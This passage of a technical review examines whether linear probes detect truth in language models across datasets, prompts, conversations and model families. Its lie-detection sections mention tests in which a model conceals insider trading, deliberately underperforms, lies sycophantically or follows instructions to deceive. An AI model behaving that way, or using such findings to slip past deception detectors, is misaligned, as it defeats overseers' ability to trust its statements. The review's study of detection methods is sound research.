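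The results may have been inflated because, where a dataset had no wrong answers, Liu and colleagues usually had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write convincing false ones. A probe that detected the style of those models would transfer across many of the datasets. But detecting that style would not help on test sets that come with their own wrong options, and the mean difference still scored 83% on SciQ (a set of science questions), 73% on Story Cloze, 71% on CoPA and 60% on HellaSwag.

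Cho and colleagues ran a smaller but more recent version of the experiment with probes restricted to five partial least squares dimensions. They trained on three of four datasets and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each of TruthfulQA, SciQ, CommonsenseQA (common-sense questions) and FEVER (claims for fact-checking). The table shows averages over SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. Its final column comes from separate runs with eight dimensions, in which they trained and tested on the same dataset.

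| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on the three other datasets | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

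Joint training raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five larger models, but barely helped the three GPT-2 models. Only the five larger models are instruction-tuned, so the results don't separate the effect of size from that of tuning. The figures also vary somewhat between sets of runs. After training on TruthfulQA alone, Qwen2-1.5B averaged 0.53 in one set and about 0.65 in another.

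Cho and colleagues conclude that probes trained on a single dataset fail because they point in the wrong direction, and that training on several datasets corrects this. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the only single dataset they tried was TruthfulQA, whose questions were chosen to elicit misconceptions. Perhaps a probe trained on SciQ alone would have worked well on CommonsenseQA, since both consist of short multiple-choice questions. The gain would then come from including one similar dataset rather than from combining several. Training a probe on each dataset and testing it on every other would show which explanation is right.

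They excluded HaluEval from the averages. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, although a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. They interpret the low scores as evidence that the truth signal points in another direction. But HaluEval's accurate and hallucinated answers differ greatly in length, so a reversed length cue is at least as likely an explanation.

The same study includes one of the few direct tests of whether low rank itself helps transfer. Cho and colleagues trained two probes on Qwen2-7B's activations for TruthfulQA, one on all 3,584 dimensions and one on five.

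| Test data | All dimensions | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| FEVER | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The restriction raised the average AUROC by about 0.13. In the same model, joint training raised it by a further 0.24, so the choice of training data mattered more than the rank. It is also unclear whether five dimensions are better than one, because a few partial least squares dimensions keep the probe close to the mean difference, and the comparison did not include the mean difference alone.

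### Why the results on mixtures disagree

Azizian and colleagues conclude that training a probe on a mixture of tasks doesn't solve the problem of transfer, while Cho and colleagues conclude that it largely does. They differ partly because they use different baselines. Azizian and colleagues compare the mixture-trained probe with one trained on the target task, while Cho and colleagues compare it with one trained on TruthfulQA, which is much easier to beat. The joint probes of Cho and colleagues also fall short of probes trained on the target task, by 0.03 to 0.14 in the five larger models.

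The joint-training study also covers a narrower range of tasks. All four of its datasets contain short claims or answers that draw mainly on facts and common sense, while the other study includes biology, reading comprehension and mathematics. When the other study's mixture excludes GSM8K, the only mathematics problems left are the simpler ones in SVAMP, and Poulis and colleagues found that probes often fail to transfer from easier to harder arithmetic.

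The most important difference is probably who wrote the answers. Cho and colleagues gave the models correct and incorrect answers supplied with the datasets. The model would often never have given the incorrect ones itself, so a probe can do well by detecting whether an answer is one the model would give. That cue could work on any question-answering dataset the model is good at. It is nearly useless on answers the model wrote, because those are all answers it would give, right or wrong.

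One small experiment supports this explanation. On CommonsenseQA, Cho and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.957 with supplied answers. When they applied the same five dimensions to answers that Qwen2-7B chose itself, the AUROC fell to 0.688. The test used only about 200 of the model's answers. Part of the drop may come from the format, because the model gave a letter instead of the full text. Armstrong and colleagues had a similar failure. They had a model write five answers to each TriviaQA question, then used the ARC-Challenge direction to pick one. The picked answer was correct for 35.3% of questions, compared with 36.0% for always taking the model's most likely answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. They attribute the failure to the change of format.

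The choice of layer is a less likely explanation, because Azizian and colleagues found similar results at 75% of the model's depth, close to the layer that Cho and colleagues used for Qwen2-7B. Rank may matter more, since one study used five dimensions and the other used the full activation, and using five dimensions improved transfer from TruthfulQA. Separating these causes would require running both kinds of probe on supplied and self-written answers to the same questions.

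### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis of Ying and colleagues is the broadest attempt to reconcile the two views. They propose that a model contains truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work everywhere to ones that work for a single kind of statement. A probe trained on one dataset learns some mixture of these, so the model may have a general direction even if the probe transfers poorly, and specific directions even if it transfers well.

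To test this, they built datasets for five kinds of truth:

| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers. | Captain America's real name is Tony Stark. |
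| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information: "This is not wrong." | The same action: "This is wrong." |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four kinds. The ethical set contains 4,000 short examples from an existing collection.

They also built two datasets of lies. For the sycophantic lies, they first recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics and treated these as its beliefs. They then repeated the questions with a short biography of an expert who states an answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the expert's. Each lie has an honest counterpart with the same biography and question, in which the expert states the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both versions, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement.

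In the second set, expectation-inverted lies, each example begins with an instruction to act as a dishonest person making statements about the world, followed by a true or false statement. Because the instruction calls for falsehoods, Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies and the false ones as honest.

Adding three existing tests of deception brought the total to ten datasets. In these three tests, the model conceals insider trading, deliberately underperforms or lies while playing a role. The main results come from logistic regression on activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over the tokens of the model's statement.

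Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on one another's data. One trained on definitions, for instance, reached 0.99 on empirical facts. They also worked on some of the three deception tests, but scored only about 0.55 on both new sets of lies.

The good transfer between kinds of truth may be partly due to wording. Gemini wrote true claims and then made them false, and one suggested method was to insert "not" or "no". Negation words are therefore probably much more common in the false statements, and a probe that detected them would score higher on four of the five datasets. Negation alone can't explain an AUROC of 0.99, since many of the false statements contain no such word, but the imbalance makes these datasets a weaker test than ones that balance negation, such as those of Bürger and colleagues.

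The failure on sycophantic lies could have two causes. Ying and colleagues attribute it to how the model represents sycophancy, and report that it is less severe in models before chat training. But the datasets also differ in format and difficulty. A probe trained on simple sentences has to judge a reply such as "I believe the best answer is (D)", whose truth depends on a technical question several lines earlier. It might fail on such replies even without any pressure to agree. Testing the probes on right and wrong answer letters with no biography in the prompt would show how much of the failure comes from sycophancy.

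An AUROC near 0.5 on the expectation-inverted lies is odd for a different reason. True statements are labelled as lies here, so a probe that tracked literal truth should have had an AUROC close to 0, while one that tracked whether the speaker was following the instruction should have been close to 1. The result suggests that the instruction disrupted the literal truth signal or that the probes partly tracked both literal truth and instruction-following. Transfer in the other direction was clearly reversed, with an AUROC of about 0.28 for a probe trained on the expectation-inverted lies and tested on the five kinds of truth.

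### One probe for all ten datasets

Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the datasets together, and it did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on single datasets fails to recover it.

However, the direction can't represent literal truth. To succeed on the expectation-inverted set, it has to rank false statements above true ones when the prompt instructs the model to be dishonest, and true statements above false ones otherwise. It must therefore use some component of the activations that reverses with the instruction, much as the polarity-sensitive direction reverses with "not". Something like "appropriate in this context" may describe it better than "true".

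A probe can score well on every training domain even if the domains share no truth signal, as in the example with cities and chemistry. If truth shifted statements about history along a third perpendicular axis, a probe along the direction (1, 1) would perform at chance on them. With 8,192 dimensions and ten datasets, a linear probe can easily combine ten separate signals in this way.

Testing whether a direction is general requires a domain left out of training. Liu and colleagues and Cho and colleagues ran such tests and found partial success. The closest equivalent in the study by Ying and colleagues is the transfer from ordinary statements to sycophantic lies, which was poor even though they had covered several kinds of truth. They sensibly recommend training on the most varied data available without assuming that it covers new kinds of deception.

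### Comparing probes by the scores they give

Ordinary cosine similarity treats every direction in activation space equally, but activations hardly vary in most directions. Ying and colleagues estimated that their data effectively occupied no more than 100 or 200 of the 8,192 dimensions. A probe's weights along the remaining dimensions barely affect its scores but still count in full towards the cosine.

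The covariance-weighted cosine introduced earlier corrects for this. With Σ as the covariance matrix of all the test activations, its value for probes w_A and w_B is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B)).

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the expression is the correlation between the two sets of scores.

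Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variance 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and take w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is

(1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8,

so the probes seem to point in nearly opposite directions. The weighted version is

(100 × 1 − 1 × 9) / (100 × 1 + 1 × 9) = 91 / 109 ≈ 0.83.

A statement at (10, 1) scores 13 with one probe and 7 with the other, and a statement at (−10, 1) scores −7 and −13. The two probes rank most statements in the same order because the coordinate they weight differently barely varies.

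This helps explain why the weighted cosine predicted transfer much better than the ordinary one, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.56. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the weighted version's R² was always at least 0.95, while the ordinary version's ranged from 0.01 to 0.55.

A probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of a near-perfect probe must also rank the statements well, so the close fit is less surprising than it looks. Training the near-perfect probe requires labels, which a researcher could use to measure the AUROC directly.

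The choice of similarity measure affects how much weight earlier claims of orthogonality should carry. Ying and colleagues found ordinary cosines near zero for most pairs of datasets, including pairs with almost perfect transfer. Azizian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.59 between ordinary cosine and loss of AUROC, which Ying and colleagues attribute to the choice of measure. Azizian and colleagues also found that sparse probes for different tasks use largely different coordinates, but a related objection applies. When several coordinates carry similar information, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the others, so two probes can use different coordinates and still give similar scores.

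Sampling noise also lowers ordinary cosines. Given the signal-to-noise ratio that Armstrong and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-1.5B, two directions estimated from separate samples of 50 ARC-Challenge questions would have a cosine of at most about 0.6, even though both estimate the same direction. They found a cosine of −0.02 between ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, which is far below that ceiling, so noise alone can't explain their low similarities. None of these points affects the transfer failures, which Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

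### Removing general directions to find specific ones

It is easy to find a direction that works on every dataset, by training on all of them. To find directions that work on only one, Ying and colleagues used a two-stage version of repeated removal, which they call Stratified INLP:

1. Train a probe on all domains together, save its direction and delete that direction from the activations. Repeat this several times to collect the general directions.
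2. Do the same with groups of related domains, to remove directions that only some domains share.
3. Using what remains, train probes on each domain separately and save their directions as domain-specific.

The first two steps form the removal stage for shared directions, and the last is the search for specific ones. The accuracy of the first general direction ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next few directions also worked across all the domains. After the removals, probes could still classify their own domain well but were close to chance on most others. (The paper is inconsistent about how much it removed first. The main text lists 14 shared directions and the appendix lists 22.)

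These results fit the hypothesis, but they would also be likely under less interesting explanations. Finding several general directions in a row does not show that there are several general features, because each trained probe misses part of the mean difference, and the next probe can then detect what remains. The first general direction could also be a sum of separate signals, like (1, 1) in the example. Ying and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why the general direction was poor at steering the model's answers.

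The domain-specific directions are even harder to interpret. The procedure removes everything that works across domains, so whatever remains is domain-specific by construction. It might be a special form of truth, or it might just as easily be an accident of the dataset, such as a turn of phrase common in the honest replies about insider trading. A good score on held-out examples from the same dataset can't distinguish between these, but a test on a second dataset of the same kind, with different wording, could. For example, a direction specific to fiction would be more likely to be a truth direction if it also worked on statements about fiction from another source.

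Ying and colleagues also looked for directions of intermediate generality by using LEACE to erase one kind of truth from the activations, then retraining probes for the other kinds and repeating the transfer tests. Linear probes performed no better than chance on the erased kind. Probes for the other kinds remained almost perfect on their own data, but now transferred well to some domains and failed completely on others. Which transfers failed depended on the kind of truth they had erased.

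This is the strongest evidence that domains partly share truth directions. If all domains shared one truth direction and nothing else, erasing it for one kind of truth would have destroyed it for all, whereas with no sharing, transfer between the other kinds would have been unchanged. The selective failures suggest that domains overlap in groups, although some groups may share a wording cue rather than a form of truth.

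To estimate how large the overlaps are, they fitted a model that divides activation space into parts, each belonging to a particular set of domains. They assumed that a probe's AUROC above chance is the sum of its reliance on the parts it shares with the test domain. Parts shared by three to six domains got the most weight. This estimate is weak support for the hypothesis, because AUROC can't exceed 1 and doesn't add up in this way. The fitting procedure also applies the same penalty to a part shared by six domains as to a part used by one. A widely shared part explains more of the transfer results for that penalty, so the method is biased towards sharing from the start.

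## The effect of prompts and context

Most of the probes described so far read a bare statement, with nothing before or after it. In practice, a statement usually comes inside a prompt or a conversation. The prompt might ask the model to judge the statement or supply information that bears on it, and other remarks might follow the statement before the probe takes its reading. Only the added information should affect how likely the statement is to be true. (Changing the statement's own wording, for example with typos, is a separate problem. Haller and colleagues report that it weakened the signal across the models they tested.)

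### Asking the model to judge a statement

Poulis and colleagues trained separate probes on bare statements and on the same statements with text around them. The table compares the resulting directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Text before the statement | Text after it | Similarity to the bare-statement direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the following correct? | Answer: | Low, and near zero for simple facts |
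| Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE? | Answer: | Mostly low |
| Is the following correct? | None | High |
| Green table running bright. | Answer: | Low in most layers, but higher than with a question |
| Read the following sentence. | Answer: | Low in most layers, but higher than with a question |

For simple facts, the directions learned with and without a question were almost orthogonal in early and middle layers. For arithmetic and counting, they became more similar in the last layers. Differently worded questions gave very similar directions.

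The third row shows that a question on its own changes the geometry of truth probes very little, although Poulis and colleagues conclude that instructions change it. The word "Answer" seems to be essential, probably because the probe then reads the model's activations when the model is about to reply. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made almost no difference, so the punctuation mark itself isn't responsible. After "Answer:", the probe may detect the reply the model is preparing, whereas at the statement's own full stop it can only detect whatever the model happens to have computed while processing the statement. The shared ending may also partly explain why differently worded questions gave similar directions. Poulis and colleagues did not test a template with "Answer:" and no sentence before the statement, which would show the effect of the cue alone.

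Probes trained on bare statements also transferred better to the question format than these low similarities suggest. On simple facts and their negations, performance dropped sharply only at particular layers. On arithmetic it fell but did not collapse, and on the counting tasks the gap was large throughout. As with transfer between topics, ordinary cosine similarity poorly predicts whether two probes rank statements similarly.

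Adding a question improved transfer between tasks more clearly. At layer 25, a probe trained on two-operation sums transferred poorly to simple statements about cities when both were bare. With a question around both, its average AUROC was 0.96. The AUROC of a probe trained on single-operation sums rose from 0.96 to 1.0. The nonsense sentence and the request to read had no such effect, so "Answer:" alone can't explain the improvement. A question may help because it gives sums and facts a common output, "yes" or "no", which a single direction can track. If so, the probe would be reading the model's answer and would repeat the model's mistakes.

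Transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed poor with every instruction, and an instruction that mentioned arithmetic helped less than a general one. In the two Gemma models, the main improvement was in transfer from counting tasks, rather than arithmetic, to simple facts.

### Adding evidence

New evidence should change a probe's score. If Q is a premise and H a hypothesis, Bayes' rule gives

log-odds(H given Q) = log-odds(H) + log [p(Q | H) / p(Q | not H)].

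A linear probe's score is an estimate of log-odds, so relevant evidence should move a statement along the truth direction. Irrelevant text has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the score. The formula gives no reason to expect either kind of text to change the direction itself.

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether probe scores change as they should when the context changes. One example asks whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there. The prompt calls each premise "correct" or "incorrect", then does the same for one of the two answers. In other versions, they replaced the premises with unrelated ones or random characters, or left them out. The table shows average probabilities from logistic regression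 probes on Llama-2-7B, each at its most accurate layer.

| Answer and premises | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Supported answer, premises affirmed | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Supported answer, premises denied | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Contradicted answer, premises affirmed | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Contradicted answer, premises denied | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Both probes responded to premises in the right direction, even the one trained without them. But they also responded to irrelevant text. For the probe trained without premises, random characters changed the probability 1.04 times as much as the real premises did, and unrelated premises 0.90 times as much. Training with premises lowered these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58.

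The ratios can exaggerate the problem. If a real premise moves a probability from 0.90 to 0.92 and an unrelated one moves it to 0.88, the ratio is 1, although neither change is important. This could easily happen with school science questions whose answers the model learned in training. But the ratios were just as high in a second dataset, which describes pictures that the model isn't given, so what the model learned in training can't be the whole explanation.

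### Trusting the text or the model's own knowledge

Suppose the prompt denies a premise that the model has good reason to accept. The model could take the denial at face value or rely on what it learned in training. To distinguish these, let

r = [p(H, premise denied) − p(H)] / [p(H, premise affirmed) − p(H)].

If a probe takes the text at face value, denying a supporting premise should not make the hypothesis more likely, so r should be zero or negative. If only the model's own view of the premise matters, affirming the premise has the same effect as denying it, so r = 1. Schouten and colleagues measure departures from face value by max(r, 0) and departures from the model's own view by |r − 1|. The two measures always add up to at least 1, so no probe can score zero on both.

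On the science questions, the probe trained without premises had an average face-value error of 0.21 and an average own-view error of 1.36, so its scores mostly followed the text. On the picture descriptions, by contrast, a probe trained with premises had a face-value error of 0.79 and an own-view error of 0.28. Supported hypotheses scored 0.90 after an affirmed description and still 0.81 after a denied one.

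That can't reflect the model's own information about the picture, because it has none. The words in the description seem to have mattered more than whether the prompt presented them as correct, much as adding "not" to a sentence leaves the association between "Paris" and "France" intact. A more charitable explanation is that a description presented as incorrect can still be mostly right. If there are only three children, "Four children are playing in some water" is incorrect, but it is probably still true that the children are wet.

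Training OLMo-7B to follow instructions also made its later layers treat assertions as true more than those of the base version did.

Schouten and colleagues also moved the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B. Supported answers became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and contradicted answers became more probable. The position of a premise along the direction therefore affects how the model represents a later statement, at least in part.

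### Rotation and magnitude

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, asked whether the direction itself changes when a prompt includes a relevant passage. They used four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and material that included fact-checks, film synopses and legal documents. For each statement, they told the model which answer to give, "Yes" or "No", and recorded the activation just before its reply. They define the statement's truth vector as

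v = (activation when told to give the correct answer) − (activation when told to give the incorrect one).

They then measured the angle between v with the passage and v without it, and the ratio of the two squared lengths.

The angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers, then fell sharply. It reached its minimum near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and between layers 20 and 25 in two smaller models. The minimum was above zero in every model, and in later layers the angle either levelled off or rose again. The length ratio usually peaked in the middle layers. At the last layer it was between 1.01 and 1.34 for Llama, and between 0.85 and 1.26 for the other models. The ratio uses squared lengths, so 1.34 means that one vector is about 16% longer than the other.

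However, the angle does not isolate truth. For a true statement, v includes the difference between preparing to say "Yes" and preparing to say "No". For a false statement, it includes the same difference with the sign reversed. So

v = su + t,

where u is the difference between "Yes" and "No", s is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and t is the part that depends on correctness. If u is much longer than t, the angle mostly measures whether u has changed, whatever happens to t. The convergence in the middle layers could therefore mean only that the models represent the requested answer in much the same way with and without the passage. Averaging v over equal numbers of true and false statements before measuring the angle would cancel u. Adarsh and colleagues averaged the angles instead.

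In Llama, passages that contradicted what the model learned in training rotated the final-layer vector by 13 to 22 degrees more than five kinds of random or mismatched text did. Passages that agreed with the model's knowledge rotated it by anywhere from 10 degrees less than random text to 2 degrees more. Mistral showed a similar contrast. In the two smaller models, the differences in angle were mostly small or negative, and relevant passages tended to lengthen the vector instead. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that smaller models have less room to represent contexts as separate directions, but four models from four families are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences.

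The extra rotation could be a defect, since a probe trained without passages would presumably work less well with them, but it could also be a correct response to evidence. Suppose a persuasive passage leads the model to accept a false statement. The activation for the "incorrect" answer then moves to the side that represents truth, so t reverses. The measured angle grows even though the truth direction has not changed. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could train a probe without passages, apply it with them, and score it against both the facts and what the passage implies. A good score against what the passage implies would show that the old direction still works and that the model has changed its assessment.

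Adarsh and colleagues also kept only statements for which the model gave the requested answer in all four prompts. When the passages agreed with its knowledge, Llama did so only 41% of the time. The excluded statements may include those that the evidence affected most.

### When the statement comes earlier in a conversation

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations in which an assistant makes the statement. They tested probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, always at the last token. Probes trained on bare statements worked well on conversations that ended with the statement, but very poorly when unrelated small talk followed it. Neither training on one of the short conversation formats nor using TTPD, the classifier with separate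 directions for truth and polarity, helped.

The activations were centred separately for each format and topic, so the failure comes from the probe's direction rather than its threshold. A probe that needs this centring can't classify a single conversation in an unfamiliar format. Lowering the probe's rank by restricting it to the first 100 principal components of its training data improved transfer only slightly, and longer conversations remained a problem.

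The architecture suggests that the difference between the short and long versions comes from where the probe reads, which is a simpler explanation than a change in how the model represents truth. Later tokens can't affect earlier activations, so the small talk leaves the activation at the end of the assistant's statement unchanged, and a probe reading there would give the same score in both versions. The information is missing, or arranged differently, only at the new last token, where the earlier claim is of little use for predicting what comes next. A practical detector could read the end of every sentence the assistant writes, although it would miss a reply that is misleading only in combination with others.

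As another solution, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens ended every conversation, in training and testing, with a fixed phrase telling the model to consider whether the conversation contained truths or lies. This greatly improved transfer from short conversations to long ones, but slightly worsened transfer among the short formats. A control phrase about counting letters also helped, but less. Part of the gain therefore comes from giving every conversation the same ending, and the rest from asking about truth. As with "Answer:", a probe applied after such a request may be detecting the model's verdict.

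### Instructions to deceive

A more adversarial prompt tells the model to give the wrong verdict. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the honest instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. For negated statements, the figures were 93% and 32%, so the model often failed to follow the deceptive instruction on those.

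Long and colleagues trained separate probes for each instruction to predict the answer that instruction called for. At layer 16 of Llama, TTPD's accuracy was 83% with the honest instruction, 86% with the neutral one and 79% with the deceptive one. They conclude that the factual signal survives and that later layers switch the answer.

Training and testing a probe under the deceptive instruction can't establish whether it tracks truth or the model's planned answer. The instruction calls for "False" whenever the statement is true, so the labels for the planned answer are the truth labels reversed. Reversing every label reverses w but leaves the accuracy unchanged, so a probe for truth and a probe for the planned answer would score equally well. A researcher could distinguish them by training a probe under the honest instruction and applying it under the deceptive one. An AUROC near 1 would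 mean that the probe tracks truth, and one near 0 that it tracks the answer. Ying and colleagues ran a similar test in another format, using expectation-inverted lies, and the result was close to chance, which fits neither explanation.

Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama, the average features under honest and deceptive instructions diverged most between layers 10 and 16. The averages under honest and neutral instructions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in every layer, so the divergence is not just a reaction to any change in wording. But these averages pool true and false statements. If a deceptive instruction moved every activation by the same amount, the averages could differ greatly while the mean difference between true and false statements stayed the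 same. The shift could help to detect an instruction to deceive, but it isn't evidence that the truth direction has flipped.

### Changing what counts as true

Changing the training labels can also move a probe's boundary, even when the prompt and the activations stay the same. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* trains a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrains it after relabelling as "true" some statements that are neither true nor false. Relabelling statements about invented entities reversed up to 40% of the probe's judgements, compared with at most 8.2% for statements from familiar fiction.

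Such a change need not mean that the model's representation of truth is unstable. Take the earlier example in which true statements average (1, 1), false ones (−1, 1) and those that are neither (0, −1). With equal numbers in each class, the mean-difference direction for "true" is (1.5, 1). If the third class also counts as true, the direction becomes

(0.5, 0) − (−1, 1) = (1.5, −1).

The probe has rotated by 67 degrees, even though the activations are unchanged and the first coordinate still separates true from false statements perfectly. The size of the rotation depends on where the relabelled statements lie in activation space, so the experiment is better evidence about how models represent unfamiliar names than about how firmly they represent facts.

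The 40% is also an extreme case. A later version of the paper covers 21 models and reports how often the new probe rejected true statements that the old one had accepted. The median was below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word definitions. The models' own answers were much less stable when the researchers put matching assumptions into the prompt. Assumptions about invented places led models to stop accepting a median of 51% to 53% of the true statements about cities that they had accepted before, compared with 17% to 27% for fictional places.

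## What is shared between models

The transfer results so far concern probes that stay within one model. Researchers who describe truth representations as shared between models can mean any of three claims:

- Existence: each model has some direction or subspace of its own that separates true statements from false ones.
- Structure: these subspaces have the same internal organisation. For example, the truth directions for "mother tongue" and "official language" might be close together in every model.
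- Transfer: a probe trained on one model works on another.

The evidence gets weaker down the list.

### Why a probe can't simply move

A probe trained on GPT-2 has 768 weights, but an activation in Qwen2-7B has 3,584 numbers, so the score wᵀh is undefined. Even when two models have the same width, as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B do with 4,096 dimensions, nothing makes the 17th coordinate of one correspond to the 17th coordinate of the other.

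We could copy a model with two-dimensional activations, rotate the copy's activations by 90 degrees and adjust its weights so that it gives the same output as the original on every input. If the truth direction is (1, 0) in the original, it is (0, 1) in the copy, and a probe trained on the original reads a coordinate unrelated to truth. Two separately trained models could represent truth in the same way and still differ by such a rotation. As *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) points out, models also differ in scale, so they must be aligned before any comparison. If a probe fails on another model without a suitable map, we learn almost nothing about whether the two models represent truth differently.

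### Which models have a consistent direction

Linear probes have found some truth signal in nearly every model tested. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* uses a harder negation test, which a model passes on a topic if probes trained on the affirmative statements have an AUROC above 0.5 on the negated ones.

| Models | Topics passed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 4 |
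| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

The paper attributes the pattern to general capability. Size alone can't explain it, because Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B differ in their results despite being about the same size, and Llama-3.1-8B matches the larger Llama-2-13B. But the pass mark is very low, and the models come from only two families.

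A probe may also fail even though the model has a general truth direction, if the polarity-sensitive direction is stronger at the layer tested. The probes read layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong in the instruct version. The topics that failed might have passed a few layers later. More capable models may represent the same things and only combine truth and polarity at an earlier layer. Memorisation could also lower the scores, since the test sets negate the same facts that the probes trained on.

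The direction in Llama-3.1-8B is useful beyond simple statements. Probes trained on affirmative and negated facts also worked on exam and trivia questions, and they generally did better on the exam questions than probes trained on such questions. The model wrote 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55% of all the answers were correct. A probe accepted 80% of them, and 64% of the accepted answers were correct, so only about 20% of the rejected ones were correct.

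### Comparing relations between directions

Directions from two models can't be compared one by one, but the angles between them can. Suppose the second model's activations are a rotated version of the first's, so that h becomes Qh, where QᵀQ = I. (Q can have more rows than columns, so the second model can be wider.) Two directions a and b become Qa and Qb, and

(Qa)ᵀ(Qb) = aᵀQᵀQb = aᵀb.

Lengths don't change either, so the cosine similarity stays the same. For example, one model might have truth directions (1, 0) for languages and (0.6, 0.8) for manufacturers, while a wider one has (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). The coordinates differ, but the angle is 53 degrees in both models.

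Vicidomini used this idea to compare 14 models from six families, all with fewer than 4 billion parameters. The comparison covered 33 relations from CounterFact, such as a person's mother tongue, a product's manufacturer and the continent a place belongs to, with 60 true–false pairs for each. For each relation in each model, Vicidomini took the top singular vector of the pair differences as the truth axis. Each model then has 528 cosines, one for every pair of axes, and the correlation between two models' lists of cosines measures how similarly their axes are arranged.

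Sampling noise lowers this correlation. To estimate by how much, Vicidomini repeated the procedure on four samples of sentences per model and measured how well each model agreed with itself. If these reliabilities are r_A and r_B, the corrected agreement is

observed correlation / √(r_A r_B).

Correcting for reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, for example, raises an observed correlation of 0.68 to 0.80. The main comparison excludes relations on which either model's axis had an AUROC of 0.6 or less. This affects OLMo-2-1B most, leaving it with as few as 13 relations, which give 78 pairwise cosines.

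All 91 pairs of models agreed to some extent, with corrected values from 0.488 to 0.983 and a mean of 0.798. The agreement was statistically significant for all but one pair. Models from the same family agreed more (0.861 on average) than models from different families (0.786). The 91 comparisons involve only 14 models, so they are far from independent. Ten of the 15 same-family pairs are between Qwen models, and three of those models are variants of the same 3-billion-parameter size.

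Because Vicidomini used ordinary cosines, the results also depend on how each model stretches its activation space. A covariance-weighted cosine between trained probes would avoid this. If activations change from h to Ah for any invertible matrix A, the covariance Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and the equivalent of a probe w is A⁻ᵀw, so w₁ᵀΣw₂ is unchanged.

### Is the shared arrangement about truth?

The design guarantees that the arrangement is absent at the embedding layer, before the model has processed anything. Every sentence ends with a full stop, so every difference at that layer is zero, and the procedure returns the same arbitrary vector for every relation. All 528 cosines therefore equal 1. This means the absence doesn't support Vicidomini's argument that the arrangement can't come from the wording of the sentences.

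A second control used an early layer, where agreement across 55 pairs of models averaged 0.027. However, the early axes also barely agreed between samples from the same model, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.12, so they were unlikely to agree between models. The two controls suggest that the arrangement forms inside the network, but it could still reflect the answer words.

The true and false sentences differ in the name of a language in pairs about mother tongues, spoken languages and official languages, and in the name of a country in pairs about citizenship and country of origin. Any model that represents languages differently from countries might group these axes in the same way, whatever it represents about truth. When Vicidomini removed the full stop, so that the last token was the answer word, the arrangement stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.775. Vicidomini presents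 this as a sign of robustness, but we would also expect it if the answer words produced the arrangement.

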